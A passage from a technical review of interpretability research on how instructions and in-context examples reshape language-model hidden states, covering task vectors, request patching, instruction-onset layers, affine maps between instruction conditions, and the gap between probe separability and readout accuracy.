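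Adding both vectors improved accuracy over adding either one, except in the base Llama 3.1 8B. But adding the same vector twice did about as well for some models and tests, so part of the gain comes from a stronger intervention rather than complementary information. The combined result is therefore weaker evidence for two separate mechanisms than the difference in attention heads is. Both vectors also act at the final token, so none of these tests measures whether the examples or instructions changed the content tokens.

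### When task information becomes usable

Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, found that Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters build up a representation of the task unevenly as they read more examples. They copied a token's whole state at one layer from a prompt with examples into a prompt without any, and checked whether the model could now do the task.

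Moving the state at the colon just before the answer into a new prompt restored the task for most of 14 simple tasks, and worked better when the source prompt had more examples. Moving states from the other formatting tokens, such as "Q" or the line break, to the same token in the new prompt almost always failed. Linear probes could still identify the task almost perfectly at all of these tokens once the model had read one complete example, so the information was present long before it took a form that could restore the task.

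The division isn't absolute, because states from the colon after "Q", before the new input had appeared, partly restored the task when the researchers moved them to the final colon. On two counting tasks, the copied state recovered less than half of the accuracy that the examples gave, even with 32 examples. When a prompt required several different tasks in a row, the final colon's state usually restored only the first. In these cases, task information may be spread over several tokens or layers, which a single-state patch would miss. The transfer tests covered only formatting tokens, so they don't show whether the examples altered the new input.

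Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *From Compression to Expansion*, followed the final token through the layers instead. For each pair of tasks, they divided the average variance within a task by the squared distance between the two tasks' mean states:

$$\frac{\mathrm{var}_1 + \mathrm{var}_2}{2\,\lVert m_1 - m_2 \rVert^2}$$

If both variances are 1 and the means are 2 apart, the ratio is 0.25. A low ratio means that prompts for the same task have similar states, clearly separated from those for other tasks. Summed over pairs of tasks, the ratio fell in the early layers, was lowest in the middle and then rose again. Copied final-token states were most effective where the ratio was lowest. In later layers, the states depended more on the new input and its answer. The ratio measures separation between tasks, unlike capacity, which Kirsanov and colleagues measured between the possible answers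 to a single task.

More examples lowered the ratio at every layer. Jiang and colleagues also corrupted one example at a time and measured the ratio at the separator inside each example. The ratio rose most at the next example, and the increase faded as more correct examples followed. This is consistent with examples altering one another, but the evidence is geometric and concerns only the separators. In Gemma 2 2B, cutting all connections through the earlier separators lowered performance by at most eight points on the five ordinary tasks with ten examples. The disturbance Jiang and colleagues measured may therefore not lie on the main path to the answer, although they studied different models.

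Hosseini and colleagues provide geometric evidence of how context changes a model's processing of the text that follows. Besides solved examples, they gave Gemma 2 27B random walks over a hidden grid in which each cell was a common word. After a long walk, the model assigned higher scores to neighbouring words in a new five-word sequence. The path of the model's states across that sequence also became straighter in the middle layers, and the two changes grew together as the context lengthened.

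In the grid task, straighter paths went with better predictions. This correlation concerns the new text, not the states of earlier examples. In prompts with solved examples, changes in straightness did not track accuracy. Hosseini and colleagues suggest that models use different strategies for continuing a sequence and for applying a task to a new input. They did not intervene on the states, so the correlation in the grid task does not establish that straighter paths caused the better predictions.

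## What an instruction changes at the final token

In Kirsanov and colleagues' study, an instruction barely changed the content tokens but clearly raised separability at the final token. This increase could mean either that the final token's state holds a request that later layers use to fetch the right content, or that it holds the content itself in a new arrangement. Later experiments found evidence of both, mostly at different depths.

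### A request that works on a different text

Variengien and Winsor (2023), in *Look Before You Leap*, copied the final token's whole state from one prompt into another. Suppose the source prompt tells a story set in Valencia and asks for the city, while the destination prompt tells a story about Bob in Paris and asks for the main character. If the patched model answers "Bob", the patch made no difference. If it answers "Valencia", the state carried a finished answer, and if it answers "Paris", the state carried only the request.

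All three outcomes occurred in the language model Pythia-2.8b. When patched before layer 13, the model still answered the destination's own question. When patched around layers 15 and 16, it answered the source's question about the destination's story, as accurately as it normally answers such questions. When patched after layer 27, it gave the source's answer.

The researchers called the middle result request patching and looked for it in 18 models with 125 million to 70 billion parameters. Their 15 tasks all involved retrieving one item from a text and ranged from questions about stories to translation and code. They tested only combinations of model and task in which the model was already more than 70% accurate. In 98 of these 106 combinations, a patch at the best layer gave the transferred answer at least 70% of the probability that the model normally gives a correct answer. One exception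 was a simple pattern-copying task, where request patching seemed to be absent in the large models.

When the question comes after the story, its effect at the final token is repackaging, because the story's states cannot depend on a question that follows them. With request patching, later layers retrieved the city from a story whose own prompt had asked for something else. Sen Sharma and colleagues later traced a similar effect to the queries of a few attention heads. Request patching also worked when the question came before the story in the source prompt and after it in the destination prompt, so the transferred state did not depend on a fixed layout.

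The steps that follow the request are less consistent. In Pythia-2.8b, the heads that contributed directly to the answer changed with superficial details of the story. One head helped retrieve the city only when the city was Cusco. The patch still seemed to use the model's normal mechanisms. Attention patterns and the components' direct effects differed by less than 12% from those in an ordinary prompt that asked the same question about the same story.

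Variengien and Winsor also used the patch to protect models from distracting text. They added passages to the stories that led the model to name the wrong city, then replaced the final token's state with one from a single trusted prompt. With the passage that misled each model most, the patch raised accuracy from 15.5% to 97.5% in Pythia-12b and from 0% to 70.5% in the much smaller Pythia-410m. The distracting text stayed in the context with its states unchanged, so restoring the request at the final token was enough to correct most answers.

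### From the instruction's words to the final token

In Pythia-2.8b, the success rate of request patching jumped from 0 to 1 between layers 14 and 15. Variengien and Winsor suspected that the model first builds the request at the question's tokens and then copies it to the final token. Patching those earlier tokens can test this.

Pola and Balasubramanian (2025), in *Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?*, studied three instruction-tuned Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. They copied a keyword's state at a single layer from the run on a source prompt to the run on a destination prompt, and measured the flip rate, the share of prompts in which the model switched to the source's answer. In one example, both prompts list a fruit, mango, and a metal, iron, and then ask for one of the two, differing only in the keyword, "fruit" or "metal".

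The flip rate was high from the earliest layers up to a certain depth, then fell close to zero. Pola and Balasubramanian located this drop by fitting two flat lines to each curve and called the layer at the break the onset of the instruction. By contrast, patching the final token in the 8-billion-parameter model did almost nothing before onset and began to change answers shortly after it.

The results show that by the onset depth, other tokens hold enough of the keyword's information that the keyword's own later states no longer matter. The paper goes further and interprets onset as the point where the model stops reading the instruction and starts carrying it out. Prompts with two dependent steps, such as looking up a value and then giving its first letter, had their onset at about the same depth. This would make sense if onset marks when the request spreads to other tokens, not when the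 model carries it out.

Patching the final token flipped fewer answers than patching the keyword, even at the layer where it worked best. A line about the answer's format came between the keyword and the final token, and that line's tokens may have held copies of the original request that the final token could still attend to.

As a control, Pola and Balasubramanian patched words from the content and found a flip rate of zero at every layer. The causal mask guarantees this result because the content came before the instruction, so the zero rate is not evidence that the instruction leaves the content unchanged.

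*How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) describes a similar handover in a model that processes images and text. Up to layer 19, the word in the question that named a shape carried the request. Around layer 20, an intermediate "pointer", which later heads turn into the answer, appeared at the same word. The pointer then appeared at the final colon in layers 23 to 29, where patching it succeeded in up to 78.6% of cases. From layer 30, the colon's state carried the answer letter itself. Patching any single token between the shape word and the colon did not change the answer, which suggests that the information travelled across several tokens at once.

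Instructions can also have opposing effects on the same word. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied prompts that tell a model not to use a certain word. Replacing the state at a single position with the one from a run without the instruction changed the forbidden word's probability by less than 0.01 in layers 0 to 17. When the model had obeyed, the same replacement in the last layer raised the probability by 0.38, so the late state had been suppressing the word. When the model had disobeyed, a replacement at layer 24 lowered the probability by 0.15, so the instruction had made the word more likely, probably by mentioning it.

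### Instruction vectors before the text arrives

When the instruction comes first, the model can start to represent the task before it has any text to work on. In *Patches of Nonlinearity*, Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) looked for such a representation at the instruction's last token, usually a full stop, whereas function vectors come from the end of the whole prompt.

The researchers tested OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters on eight tasks. Two of the tasks gave the model the same adjective, but one asked for its antonym and the other for its comparative form. To test whether the full stop's state was enough to set the task, the researchers replaced the instruction with one filler token. They then copied the full stop's state into the filler at one or two layers and measured how far the correct answer rose in the model's ranking.

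The answer did rise, and most strongly with particular pairs of layers. On the question of whether an animal can fly, patching layers 3 and 7 together worked much better in the 1-billion-parameter models than patching either one alone. Bigoulaeva and colleagues call the effect superadditive, meaning that the joint effect is at least as large as the sum of the separate effects:

$$f(x_i \cup x_j) \ge f(x_i) + f(x_j)$$

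Later tokens read the filler's state at many depths, which may be why patching one layer is not enough. A patch at layer 7 can't affect the heads below it. If the state is inserted at layer 3 instead, it may drift in later layers because the filler has no instruction to attend to.

The statistical tests for superadditivity are less convincing than the patching results. Some are significant even when a layer is paired with itself, such as layer 3 with layer 3. Patching the same layer twice has the same effect as patching it once, so a positive effect must be smaller than the sum of the two individual effects.

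A linear probe identified the task from the instruction vectors with more than 98% accuracy, including for paraphrased instructions. Bigoulaeva and colleagues also traced the strongest attention paths from the instruction's last token to the answer in the 1-billion-parameter models. Different tasks mostly used the same heads in the early layers and different ones later, so the researchers describe the vectors as selecting a circuit. They followed only the most-attended tokens and did not intervene on the heads.

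The experiment doesn't show whether instruction vectors work by reorganisation or repackaging. The text followed the filler token, so both the text tokens and the final token could attend to the patched state. Combining this patch with attention knockout would separate the two explanations, by blocking attention to the patched state first from the text tokens and then from the final token.

### Instruction tokens as a relay

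When the instruction follows the content, the instruction's tokens can collect that content before the final token does. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Instruction Anchor*, found this in models that process both images and text. They gave the models an image and a passage that supported different answers, followed by an instruction to use one or the other.

Attention between groups of tokens was blocked three layers at a time, mainly in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B. Stopping the answer from attending directly to the image or the passage made little difference. Stopping the instruction from attending to them clearly shifted the model towards the wrong source. The content therefore reached the answer mostly through the instruction's tokens.

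These tokens are also close to the end of the prompt, so they could have relayed the content because of their position, regardless of their meaning. To check this, the researchers compared the words that named the source with nearby words that specified the answer's format. Blocking the content's path to the format words had little effect, so position alone doesn't explain the relay.

Zhang and colleagues then applied the model's readout to the instruction tokens at each layer, a technique called the logit lens. They counted how often the requested source's answer scored higher than the other source's. In prompts the model went on to answer correctly, this happened about 50% of the time in the early layers, no better than chance, but over 95% of the time in the deep layers. The model had mostly made its choice at the instruction tokens before that choice reached the answer position.

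A small set of heads had a large influence on which source the model used. Blocking 40 heads, about 5% of the total, made Qwen2.5-VL-7B follow instructions to use the text around 60% less often. Amplifying the top 30 corrected up to about 60% of the cases where the model had used the wrong source. The damage from blocking was fairly specific, since blocking 30 heads lowered the score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, only from 68.3 to 66.9.

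This is still repackaging, since the instruction follows the content, but much of it happens at tokens before the final one. A change in the final token's state may therefore result from a selection already made at those earlier tokens.

### The same dates form a circle or clusters

A request at the final token explains how the model selects what to retrieve. The question can also determine how the retrieved content is arranged. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025) found this with dates in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*. Their prompts described three people doing something on different dates, then ended with an unfinished sentence whose answer was one of these people, such as the first to do it or the only one whose date fell in a certain season.

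The method tests whether the states fit a shape chosen in advance. The researchers first define the distance $d_{ij}$ that each pair of examples should have, then look for a linear projection $W$ of the states $x$ that reproduces these distances, by minimising

$$\sum_{i<j} \left( \lVert W(x_i - x_j) \rVert^2 - d_{ij}^2 \right)^2$$

To test for a circle, they express each date as a fraction of the year and set $d_{ij} = 2\sin(\pi \min(\delta_{ij}, 1-\delta_{ij}))$, where $\delta_{ij}$ is the difference between dates $i$ and $j$. The end of December and the start of January then nearly coincide, while dates half a year apart are a distance of 2 apart. To test for clusters, they set the distance to 0 for examples with the same label and 1 for all others. The error on examples not used for fitting, called the stress, indicates which shape fits best.

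At the last token of the prompt, a circle fitted best when the task was to order the dates, and clusters fitted best when the task was to find a season. This is again repackaging, because the dates came before the question.

The best-scoring shape may not be the only one present. Several shapes scored well on many tasks, and Tiblias and colleagues had to resample repeatedly to rank them. States that form season clusters in one projection might still form the circle of dates in another.

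Some evidence suggests that the models use this information. Adding noise to the date's own state in the first layer, along the directions the researchers had found, lowered accuracy even when it disturbed only two dimensions. The same amount of noise in random subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect. This shows that the date's features matter to the answer, but not that the model needs the new arrangement at the end of the prompt. Better-fitting shapes also correlated with higher accuracy (0.56), though only among the three Llama models that performed above chance.

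### Five maps from one instruction to another

Cheng and Kriegeskorte showed that final-token states cluster by the requested attribute, and they also measured how complicated the change in those states is when the instruction changes. They gave a model the same stories twice, once asking for the topic and once for the emotion, and recorded each story's final-token state at every layer. They then looked for a single rule that would turn every story's topic-instruction state into its emotion-instruction state.

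They compared five kinds of rule, each of which includes the simpler ones above it as special cases. Here $x$ is a state written as a row of numbers:

| Map | Formula | Effect on distances between stories |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | $x + b$ | None |
| Rotation with uniform scaling | $b + c\,(x - a)\,Q$ | Multiplies them all by $c$ |
| Rotation with axis scaling | $b + (x - a)\,Q D$ | Stretches or shrinks them along each axis |
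| Affine | $b + (x - a)\,M$ | Allows any linear mixing of dimensions |
| Nonlinear | $b + g(x - a)$ | Can also bend the arrangement |

The matrix $Q$ is a rotation or reflection, $c$ is a positive number, and $D$ scales each axis separately. $M$ can be any matrix, and $g$ is a neural network with one hidden layer of 512 units. In practice, $a$ is the average state under the old instruction and $b$ is the average under the new one, except in the translation, where $b$ is the difference between the two averages.

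Cheng and Kriegeskorte fitted each map on four-fifths of the stories and tested it on the rest, rotating the groups so that every story served as a test case. For the affine map they used ridge regression, a form of least squares that discourages large weights. With the centred states under the two instructions stacked in matrices $X_A$ and $X_B$, this gives

$$M = (X_A^\top X_A + \lambda I)^{-1} X_A^\top X_B, \qquad \lambda = 1$$

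The language models were OPT-2.7B, Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Their datasets were 1,920 stories with eight emotions and eight topics, 1,440 passages in six writing styles, and about 1,250 texts containing numbers. The models that also process images were BLIP-2, LLaVA-OneVision-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B. Their datasets were 1,600 emotional images, 1,000 everyday scenes from the COCO collection, and 1,920 photographs, most of them redrawn in artistic styles.

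The instruction pairs also varied in how the two instructions were related. Some pairs concerned different attributes, such as topic and emotion, while others concerned two values of the same attribute, such as joy and sadness. In some pairs, the old instruction was unrelated to the stimulus, for example "What is the capital of France?"

### Most of the change is a shift

To measure how well a map $f_k$ explained the change, Cheng and Kriegeskorte compared its remaining error with the total change between the two instructions:

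$$R_k^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \lVert x_i^B - f_k(x_i^A) \rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert x_i^B - x_i^A \rVert^2}$$

For example, if the states move by an average squared distance of 10 and a translation leaves an error of 3, the translation explains 70% of the change. If an affine map reduces the error to 1, it explains 90%.

The total change was small in the early layers and grew almost steadily with depth. Translation explained the largest share of the change, especially in the early layers. The more flexible maps explained smaller additional shares, mainly in the middle and deep layers, and the affine step added the most among them. This ranking held for all six groups of instruction pairs, though the shares varied between models. For example, translation explained a smaller share in the early layers of OPT-2.7B than in those of the other two language models.

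A translation adds the same vector to every story's state, so it carries no information about the individual story. We would expect a translation if the final token first receives a request. Adding a function vector is also a translation. The other maps contribute more in later layers, which fits the idea that the model has by then retrieved some content and arranged it for the task, although the variance figures alone don't establish this.

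The map also seemed to capture the instruction's meaning more than its wording. In Llama 3, maps fitted with a paraphrase of the emotion question predicted the states for the original question nearly as well, except in the earliest layers. The maps transferred less reliably to other texts. When the researchers applied maps fitted on the emotional stories to the writing-style passages, translation explained much less of the change in the deeper layers.

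### The task's geometry needs more than a shift

The share of variance a map explains says little about whether it separates the emotions. If every state moves by the same vector $b$, the difference between two stories remains

$$(x_i + b) - (x_j + b) = x_i - x_j$$

A translation could therefore explain 90% of the change and leave joyful and angry stories exactly as mixed as before.

Cheng and Kriegeskorte measured the arrangement of the stories in two ways. First, they computed the distances between all pairs of stories and rank-correlated them with ideal distances based on the labels, in which stories with the same emotion are close together. Second, they computed the silhouette score, $(b_i - a_i)/\max(a_i, b_i)$, where $a_i$ is the average distance from story $i$ to others with the same emotion and $b_i$ is the average distance to stories with the nearest other emotion. If $a_i$ is 3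 and $b_i$ is 4, the score is 0.25.

Neither measure changes under translation, or under rotation with uniform scaling. Scaling each axis separately brought the states somewhat closer to the geometry under the new instruction, but they came near it only when the map could also mix dimensions, as the affine map does. The nonlinear map brought them closer still, but its gain over the affine map was smaller than the affine map's gain over axis scaling.

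Part of the new instruction's effect on geometry therefore lies in a modest share of the total variance. This also helps explain why simple vectors have small effects on class structure but large effects on answers. Shifting the final token's state changes its queries in later layers, and so the information attention retrieves, even though the shift does not bring any two stories closer together at the layer where it is applied.

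### Patching the mapped states

To see whether the maps also changed the answers, the researchers ran the model with the old instruction and replaced the final token's state at one layer with its mapped version. They let the model generate up to 50 tokens and checked the text for the attribute in the new instruction and for its correct value. As a reference, they patched in the real state from a run with the new instruction. The rest of the prompt still contained the old instruction, so even this reference was not the same as giving the model the new one.

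Translation often made the model address the new question, and each more flexible map brought the answers closer to the reference. In examples from LLaVA-OneVision-7B, the old instruction asked whether an image contained people, and the new one asked how many. At layer 22 of 28, translation turned "yes" into a number but left "no" unchanged for images without people. Adding a rotation and uniform scaling turned "no" into "0". For one crowded image, the simpler maps gave "two", while the affine and nonlinear maps gave the reference answer, "10".

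The contrast was sharper when the old question was about the capital of France. Without a patch, the model answered "Paris" for every image. Translation changed the answer to "two" for nearly all of the seven images shown, whatever they contained. Rotation with uniform scaling gave counts that varied with the image, and five of the seven matched the reference.

This suggests that the final token's state contained some information about the number of people even under the irrelevant question, in directions that the later layers don't normally use as a count. But the patched model could still attend to the image in its remaining layers. The scaling may only have weakened variation that interfered with the new request, which let those layers compute the count from the image. A correct answer after a patch therefore doesn't prove that the patched state contained it. The geometric measures are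 better evidence on this point because they use the mapped states directly.

### Rewriting a probe for the old instruction

If an affine map describes the change well, it has a consequence for what the final token knew under the old instruction. Suppose a linear probe detects joy in the states $x_B$ under the emotion instruction, with a column of weights $w$ and an offset $\beta$. Substituting the map gives

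$$x_B w + \beta = \big(b + (x_A - a)M\big)w + \beta = x_A\,(Mw) + \big(\beta + bw - aMw\big)$$

The right-hand side is a linear probe on the states $x_A$ under the topic instruction, with weights $Mw$ and a new offset. It gives every story the same score as the original probe. The final token's state at that layer therefore contained the information needed to detect joy, in linear form, even when the model was asked for the topic.

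As a small example, suppose each state has one number for emotion and one for topic. Under the topic instruction, four stories combine emotion values of ±0.2 with topic values of ±2. The emotion instruction multiplies the emotion number by 10 and the topic number by 0.1. The silhouette score for emotion then rises from about −0.45 to 0.90, as the stories shift from being grouped by topic to being grouped by emotion, but a probe could separate the emotions perfectly in both cases. This kind of rescaling can also raise capacity.

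A large model may collect emotion at the final token even when the prompt asks for the topic because it gathers some features by default, and the instruction determines which of them become prominent. Similarly, the one-layer model that Petrov and colleagues trained appeared to compute several tasks' solutions in parallel before selecting one.

The argument works even if $M$ has no inverse. Cheng and Kriegeskorte define their affine maps with invertible matrices, but the fitted matrices generally can't be inverted because there are fewer training stories than dimensions. With 1,536 stories and the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 3 8B, the fitted $M$ sends at least 2,561 independent directions to zero. Only the converse claim, that every probe for the old instruction has a counterpart under the new one, requires an inverse. Without an inverse, the emotion instruction may remove information about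 the topic, but a linear map still cannot add information about emotion that the old state lacked.

### How far the argument reaches

The equation is exact only if the map is. Otherwise, the state under the new instruction is the map's prediction plus an error $e$, and the original probe's score contains an extra term, $ew$, that the rewritten probe's score lacks. This term can matter even when the map explains nearly all of the variance. Suppose the instruction moves the states by an average squared distance of 100, and joyful and angry stories end up at +1 and −1 along one direction. A map that predicts 0 along this direction and is right about everything else has an average squared error of 1, so it explains 99% of the change but completely misses the difference between the emotions.

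The geometric results make such a complete failure unlikely here. On held-out stories, the affine map came close to the new instruction's task geometry, which was possible only if the old states predicted much of the class structure. The nonlinear map came closer, so some of that structure may not have been linearly available. Average distances also don't show how many stories a rewritten probe would misclassify. Training emotion probes directly on the topic-instruction states would measure this without a map.

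The conclusion also applies to one layer at a time and only to zero-shot instructions. Cheng and Kriegeskorte did not test solved examples or soft prompts, which changed the geometry differently in the capacity study.

A map between final-token states also cannot show where the change began. Suppose the emotion instruction tripled the emotion component of every content token, and the final token averaged those tokens as before. An affine map would describe the result perfectly, even though the change began entirely at the content tokens. Cheng and Kriegeskorte describe the instruction as transforming the representation of the content that follows it, but they recorded only the last token of the prompt.

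This is possible whenever the instruction comes first, as it did in their prompts for OPT-2.7B. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* measured how much the states of image tokens differ between two questions about the same image. Their cosine similarity was 1.000 when the image came first, as the causal mask requires, and 0.825 when the question came first. The change was spread across the image rather than concentrated on the object in the question, so it is unclear how much of it helped the model answer.

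## Readout alignment: separable classes and wrong answers

A linear probe can use any direction in the final token's state, but the model's answer depends only on the directions its readout uses. A prompt cannot change the readout's trained weights. It can only move the final token's states so that the classes differ along directions the readout already uses.

*Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry* (Yang, Cho and colleagues, 2025) expresses this constraint as a bound on accuracy, then tracks separability and alignment through the layers of seven models.

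### Accuracy cannot exceed separability

Suppose a task has two labels, A and B, such as "positive" and "negative". Let $h_i$ be the final token's last-layer state for sentence $i$, and let $E_v$ be the readout's vector for token $v$, so the token's score for that sentence is $E_v \cdot h_i$. For a direction $u$, let $S(u)$ be the share of sentences for which $u \cdot h_i$ has the correct sign, positive for A and negative for B. The maximum separability $S^*$ is the highest $S(u)$ over all directions.

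A sentence with label A counts as correct only if A outscores every other token. It must therefore outscore B, so $(E_A - E_B)\cdot h_i$ must be positive. The same holds for label B with the sign reversed, which gives

$$\text{Acc} \;\le\; S(u_E) \;\le\; S^*, \qquad u_E = \frac{E_A - E_B}{\lVert E_A - E_B\rVert}$$

The left inequality holds because outscoring the other label is necessary for a correct answer but not sufficient. The right one holds because $u_E$ is only one of the directions that $S^*$ considers. (The printed proof for two labels has the left inequality the wrong way round, but the theorem is correct, since additional competing tokens can only lower accuracy.)

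Accuracy reaches the bound under two conditions. For every sentence, one of the two labels must have the highest score in the vocabulary, which Yang and colleagues call output alignment. The label-difference direction $u_E$ must also match the direction that best separates the classes, which they call directional alignment.

With more than two labels, the bound becomes an average of the separabilities of all pairs of classes, weighted by class size. This version is looser because a sentence whose correct label outscores three of the four other labels adds 0.75 to the average but nothing to accuracy. In this case, the stated conditions for equality can hold only if the model already labels every sentence correctly.

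The bound is also not very informative for a small sample in a high-dimensional space, where $S^*$ is almost always 1. Yang and colleagues therefore measured separability as the accuracy of a logistic classifier trained on half the states and tested on the other half. This measure is more informative but no longer a strict upper limit on the model's accuracy.

### A perfect probe and a readout at chance

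Suppose the final token's state has two numbers. The positive sentences lie at (1, 1) and (−1, 1), and the negative ones at (1, −1) and (−1, −1). The sign of the second number gives the class, so a probe scores 100%.

Now let the readout's vector for "positive" be (1, 0) and its vector for "negative" be (−1, 0). The model answers "positive" whenever the state's first number is positive. It gets one of the two positive sentences right and one of the two negative ones, so its accuracy is 50%. The states contain enough information to classify all four sentences correctly, but the readout compares the labels along the wrong direction.

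The conditions for equality are sufficient but stricter than necessary, because the match doesn't have to be exact. If the label-difference direction is (1, 2), the positive sentences score 3 and 1 and the negative sentences score −1 and −3, so all four answers are correct. Any direction within 45 degrees of the vertical gives the same result in this arrangement.

The model can also fail when the directions match perfectly. If we add a third number that equals 1 in every state, a token such as "the" with the vector (0, 0, 5) always scores 5. The two labels, with vectors (0, 1, 0) and (0, −1, 0), never score above 1. The model ranks the labels correctly for every sentence but has 0% accuracy because it never outputs either one.

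### Separability rises first and alignment later

Yang and colleagues tested three Llama 2 models, two Llama 3 models and two Gemma models, with 2 to 70 billion parameters. The six datasets covered sentiment, subjectivity, question types and whether one sentence follows from another. Prompts normally contained eight demonstrations. The comparison prompts had the new text and a cue such as "Sentiment:" but no demonstrations.

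They gauged output alignment by applying the logit lens at each layer. For directional alignment they used several measures, including the distance between the class means along $u_E$, relative to the spread within each class:

$$\frac{u_E \cdot (\bar h_A - \bar h_B)}{\sigma_{\text{within}}}$$

Another measure was the share of the total variance that lies along $u_E$. This share can mislead on its own. In the two-number example, half of the variance lies along the original label-difference direction, although that direction doesn't separate the classes at all. The distance between the means is correctly 0 there, so the composite score, which Yang and colleagues got by multiplying the two measures, would also be 0.

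With demonstrations, separability rose quickly in the early layers and then levelled off, while directional alignment started low and increased sharply from the middle layers on. Without demonstrations, alignment increased much less. Accuracy differed by 80% between the two conditions, but separability scores differed only slightly.

Part of that large difference probably comes from the choice of answer words. A prompt that ends in "Sentiment:" without examples doesn't indicate whether the next word should be "positive", "good" or the start of a longer reply. Examples show which words to use. An instruction that lists the categories would too, but Yang and colleagues did not test instructions.

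Changes to the demonstrations also acted mainly through alignment. Increasing their number from 4 to 24 barely changed separability but steadily improved alignment. Choosing demonstrations similar to the new text raised both alignment and accuracy. Replacing the labels with symbols such as "@" and "#" weakened the late rise in alignment and lowered accuracy.

On film reviews, the researchers applied the readout to the main directions in which the states varied. At layer 20 of Llama 2 70B, this gave unrelated tokens, but at layer 21 "negative" was the second most probable token. Most later layers kept the label-related directions and removed others. To test whether removing the others faster would help, the researchers kept only the mean and the ten largest directions of variation in a layer's states, then applied the readout directly. Accuracy rose by more than 10%, especially in the layers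 just after alignment began to improve. The last few layers partly reversed the process, and logit-lens accuracy dropped slightly.

Choraria, Gerogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Gated Associative Retrieval*, repeated the layer analysis on Llama 3 8B with film reviews, news topics and question types. Probe accuracy again peaked in the early-to-middle layers, and alignment rose only in the final ones. But they measured alignment as the cosine between a state and the readout vector of the correct label, which can be high even if the state points towards all the labels without distinguishing between them. The replication is therefore better evidence for the order of the two stages than for any particular account of how the directions come to match.

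Low alignment in an early layer isn't a failure in itself, because later layers can still change the form of the states. Fixed directions at intermediate layers also call for caution. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) found the direction that best promoted a concept in one context and tested it in another, where it kept at most 40% of the alignment of that context's own best direction, and less than 10% in the early layers. At layer 10, the direction that will eventually favour "positive" may therefore look nothing like the readout's vector for "positive". Low alignment at the last layer is a problem, because only the readout follows.

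### Removing two kinds of attention head

Yang and colleagues traced the two stages to two types of attention head. A previous-token head attends to the token just before the current one. An induction head attends to the tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current token. At the final colon of a prompt with examples, those tokens are the labels after the earlier colons.

The researchers ranked all heads by how strongly they showed each pattern, then set the outputs of the top 10% to zero:

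| Heads removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 80.57% |
| The same number of random heads | 79.13% |
| Previous-token heads | 33.11% |
| Induction heads | 2.50% |

Removing the previous-token heads clearly lowered separability and brought the class means closer together along the label-difference direction, but had little effect on the other alignment measures. Removing the induction heads left separability largely intact but lowered every alignment measure.

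An accuracy of 2.50% is far below what guessing among each task's two to six labels would give. Without its induction heads, the model probably stopped answering with label words, which would make sense if these heads collect those words from the examples. But the directional measures also fell, so the heads seem to affect how the classes lie relative to the labels too. In a separate test on the professions of famous people, both types of head had the same roles even when the examples did not include the correct label, so the induction heads do more than copy the right answer.

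These results explain why the outputs of such heads can serve as function vectors. Yang and colleagues added induction-head outputs to the states of prompts without examples at layer 30 of Llama 2 70B, and accuracy rose substantially.

The result for previous-token heads is harder to interpret. These heads act at every position, so removing them may have damaged the content tokens' states, the connections within the examples, or only the final token's processing. Yang and colleagues measured the effect at the final token and did not separate these possibilities.

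### Similar capacity, very different accuracy

Kirsanov and colleagues found the same kind of mismatch when they changed only the choice of examples. With five demonstrations, accuracy on the emotion task ranged from below 0.1 to about 0.6, but the capacity of the final token's states in the last layer hardly changed. Even the least accurate runs had clearly higher capacity than the instruction, and their capacity followed nearly the same course through the layers as in the most accurate runs.

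Here the classes stayed separable in runs where the model mostly chose the wrong words. This also answers the concern that capacity in the last layers might rise merely because the model has settled on the right words.

The scores below 0.1 suggest that some of the errors were words outside the label set. With five equally common emotions, a model that guessed among the labels, or always gave the same one, would score about 0.2, but here the correct label had to outscore the whole vocabulary. Systematic swaps between emotions could also produce such low scores, but they seem less likely with correctly labelled examples. Poor readout alignment in these runs may therefore mean that other tokens outscored all the labels, that the label directions fitted the classes badly, or both.

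Swapped labels led to a different failure, in which capacity barely changed but the model scored poorly on both the new labels and the original ones. The examples seem to have disturbed the usual link between classes and words without establishing the new one. If the readout had kept each word's usual meaning, accuracy on the original labels should have stayed high.

Kirsanov and colleagues attribute both failures to the readout. They inferred this by elimination, because the answers were wrong even though the classes were separable, and did not measure alignment directly. They similarly argue that training a soft prompt mainly fits the states to the readout, because soft prompts had the highest accuracy but a lower final-token capacity than demonstrations. That is plausible, since the training loss rewards the right output word, not a particular arrangement of the classes. They suggest comparing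 the readout with independently trained classifiers, which would test their explanation.

### Four accuracies from the same states

Such a comparison is more informative in steps. For two labels, we can score the same final states under four rules, each more permissive than the last. The percentages here are invented:

| Scoring rule | Accuracy | What the gain removes |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens compete | 10% | |
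| Only the two labels compete | 55% | Answers outside the label set |
| The threshold between the labels can also move | 70% | Bias towards one label |
| The boundary can also point in any direction | 95% | Mismatched directions |

The full gap between probe and readout is 85 points in this case, but only 25 of those points come from a label direction that fits the classes badly. When a study reports only the probe and readout scores, readers can't separate this cause from the others.

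Researchers often try to correct a model's bias by calibration, which adjusts the probabilities of the label words. *Token-based Decision Criteria Are Suboptimal in In-context Learning* (2024) explains that this has a limited effect because calibration works with scores the readout has already produced. If two labels' probabilities sum to 1, rescaling them and adding constants only moves the threshold along the label-difference direction. In the two-number example, both classes have first numbers of 1 and −1, so no threshold gets more than half the answers right.

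The proposed alternative, Hidden Calibration, ignores the readout. It takes labelled prompts, averages their final states within each class, and gives a new prompt the label of the nearest average, or centroid. For centroids $c_A$ and $c_B$, a state $h$ is nearer to A when

$$(c_A - c_B)\cdot h \;>\; \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\lVert c_A\rVert^2 - \lVert c_B\rVert^2\big)$$

This is again a linear boundary, but it uses the difference between the centroids instead of the difference between the label vectors, and its threshold comes from the data. In the example, the centroids are (0, 1) and (0, −1), so the new boundary classifies every sentence correctly.

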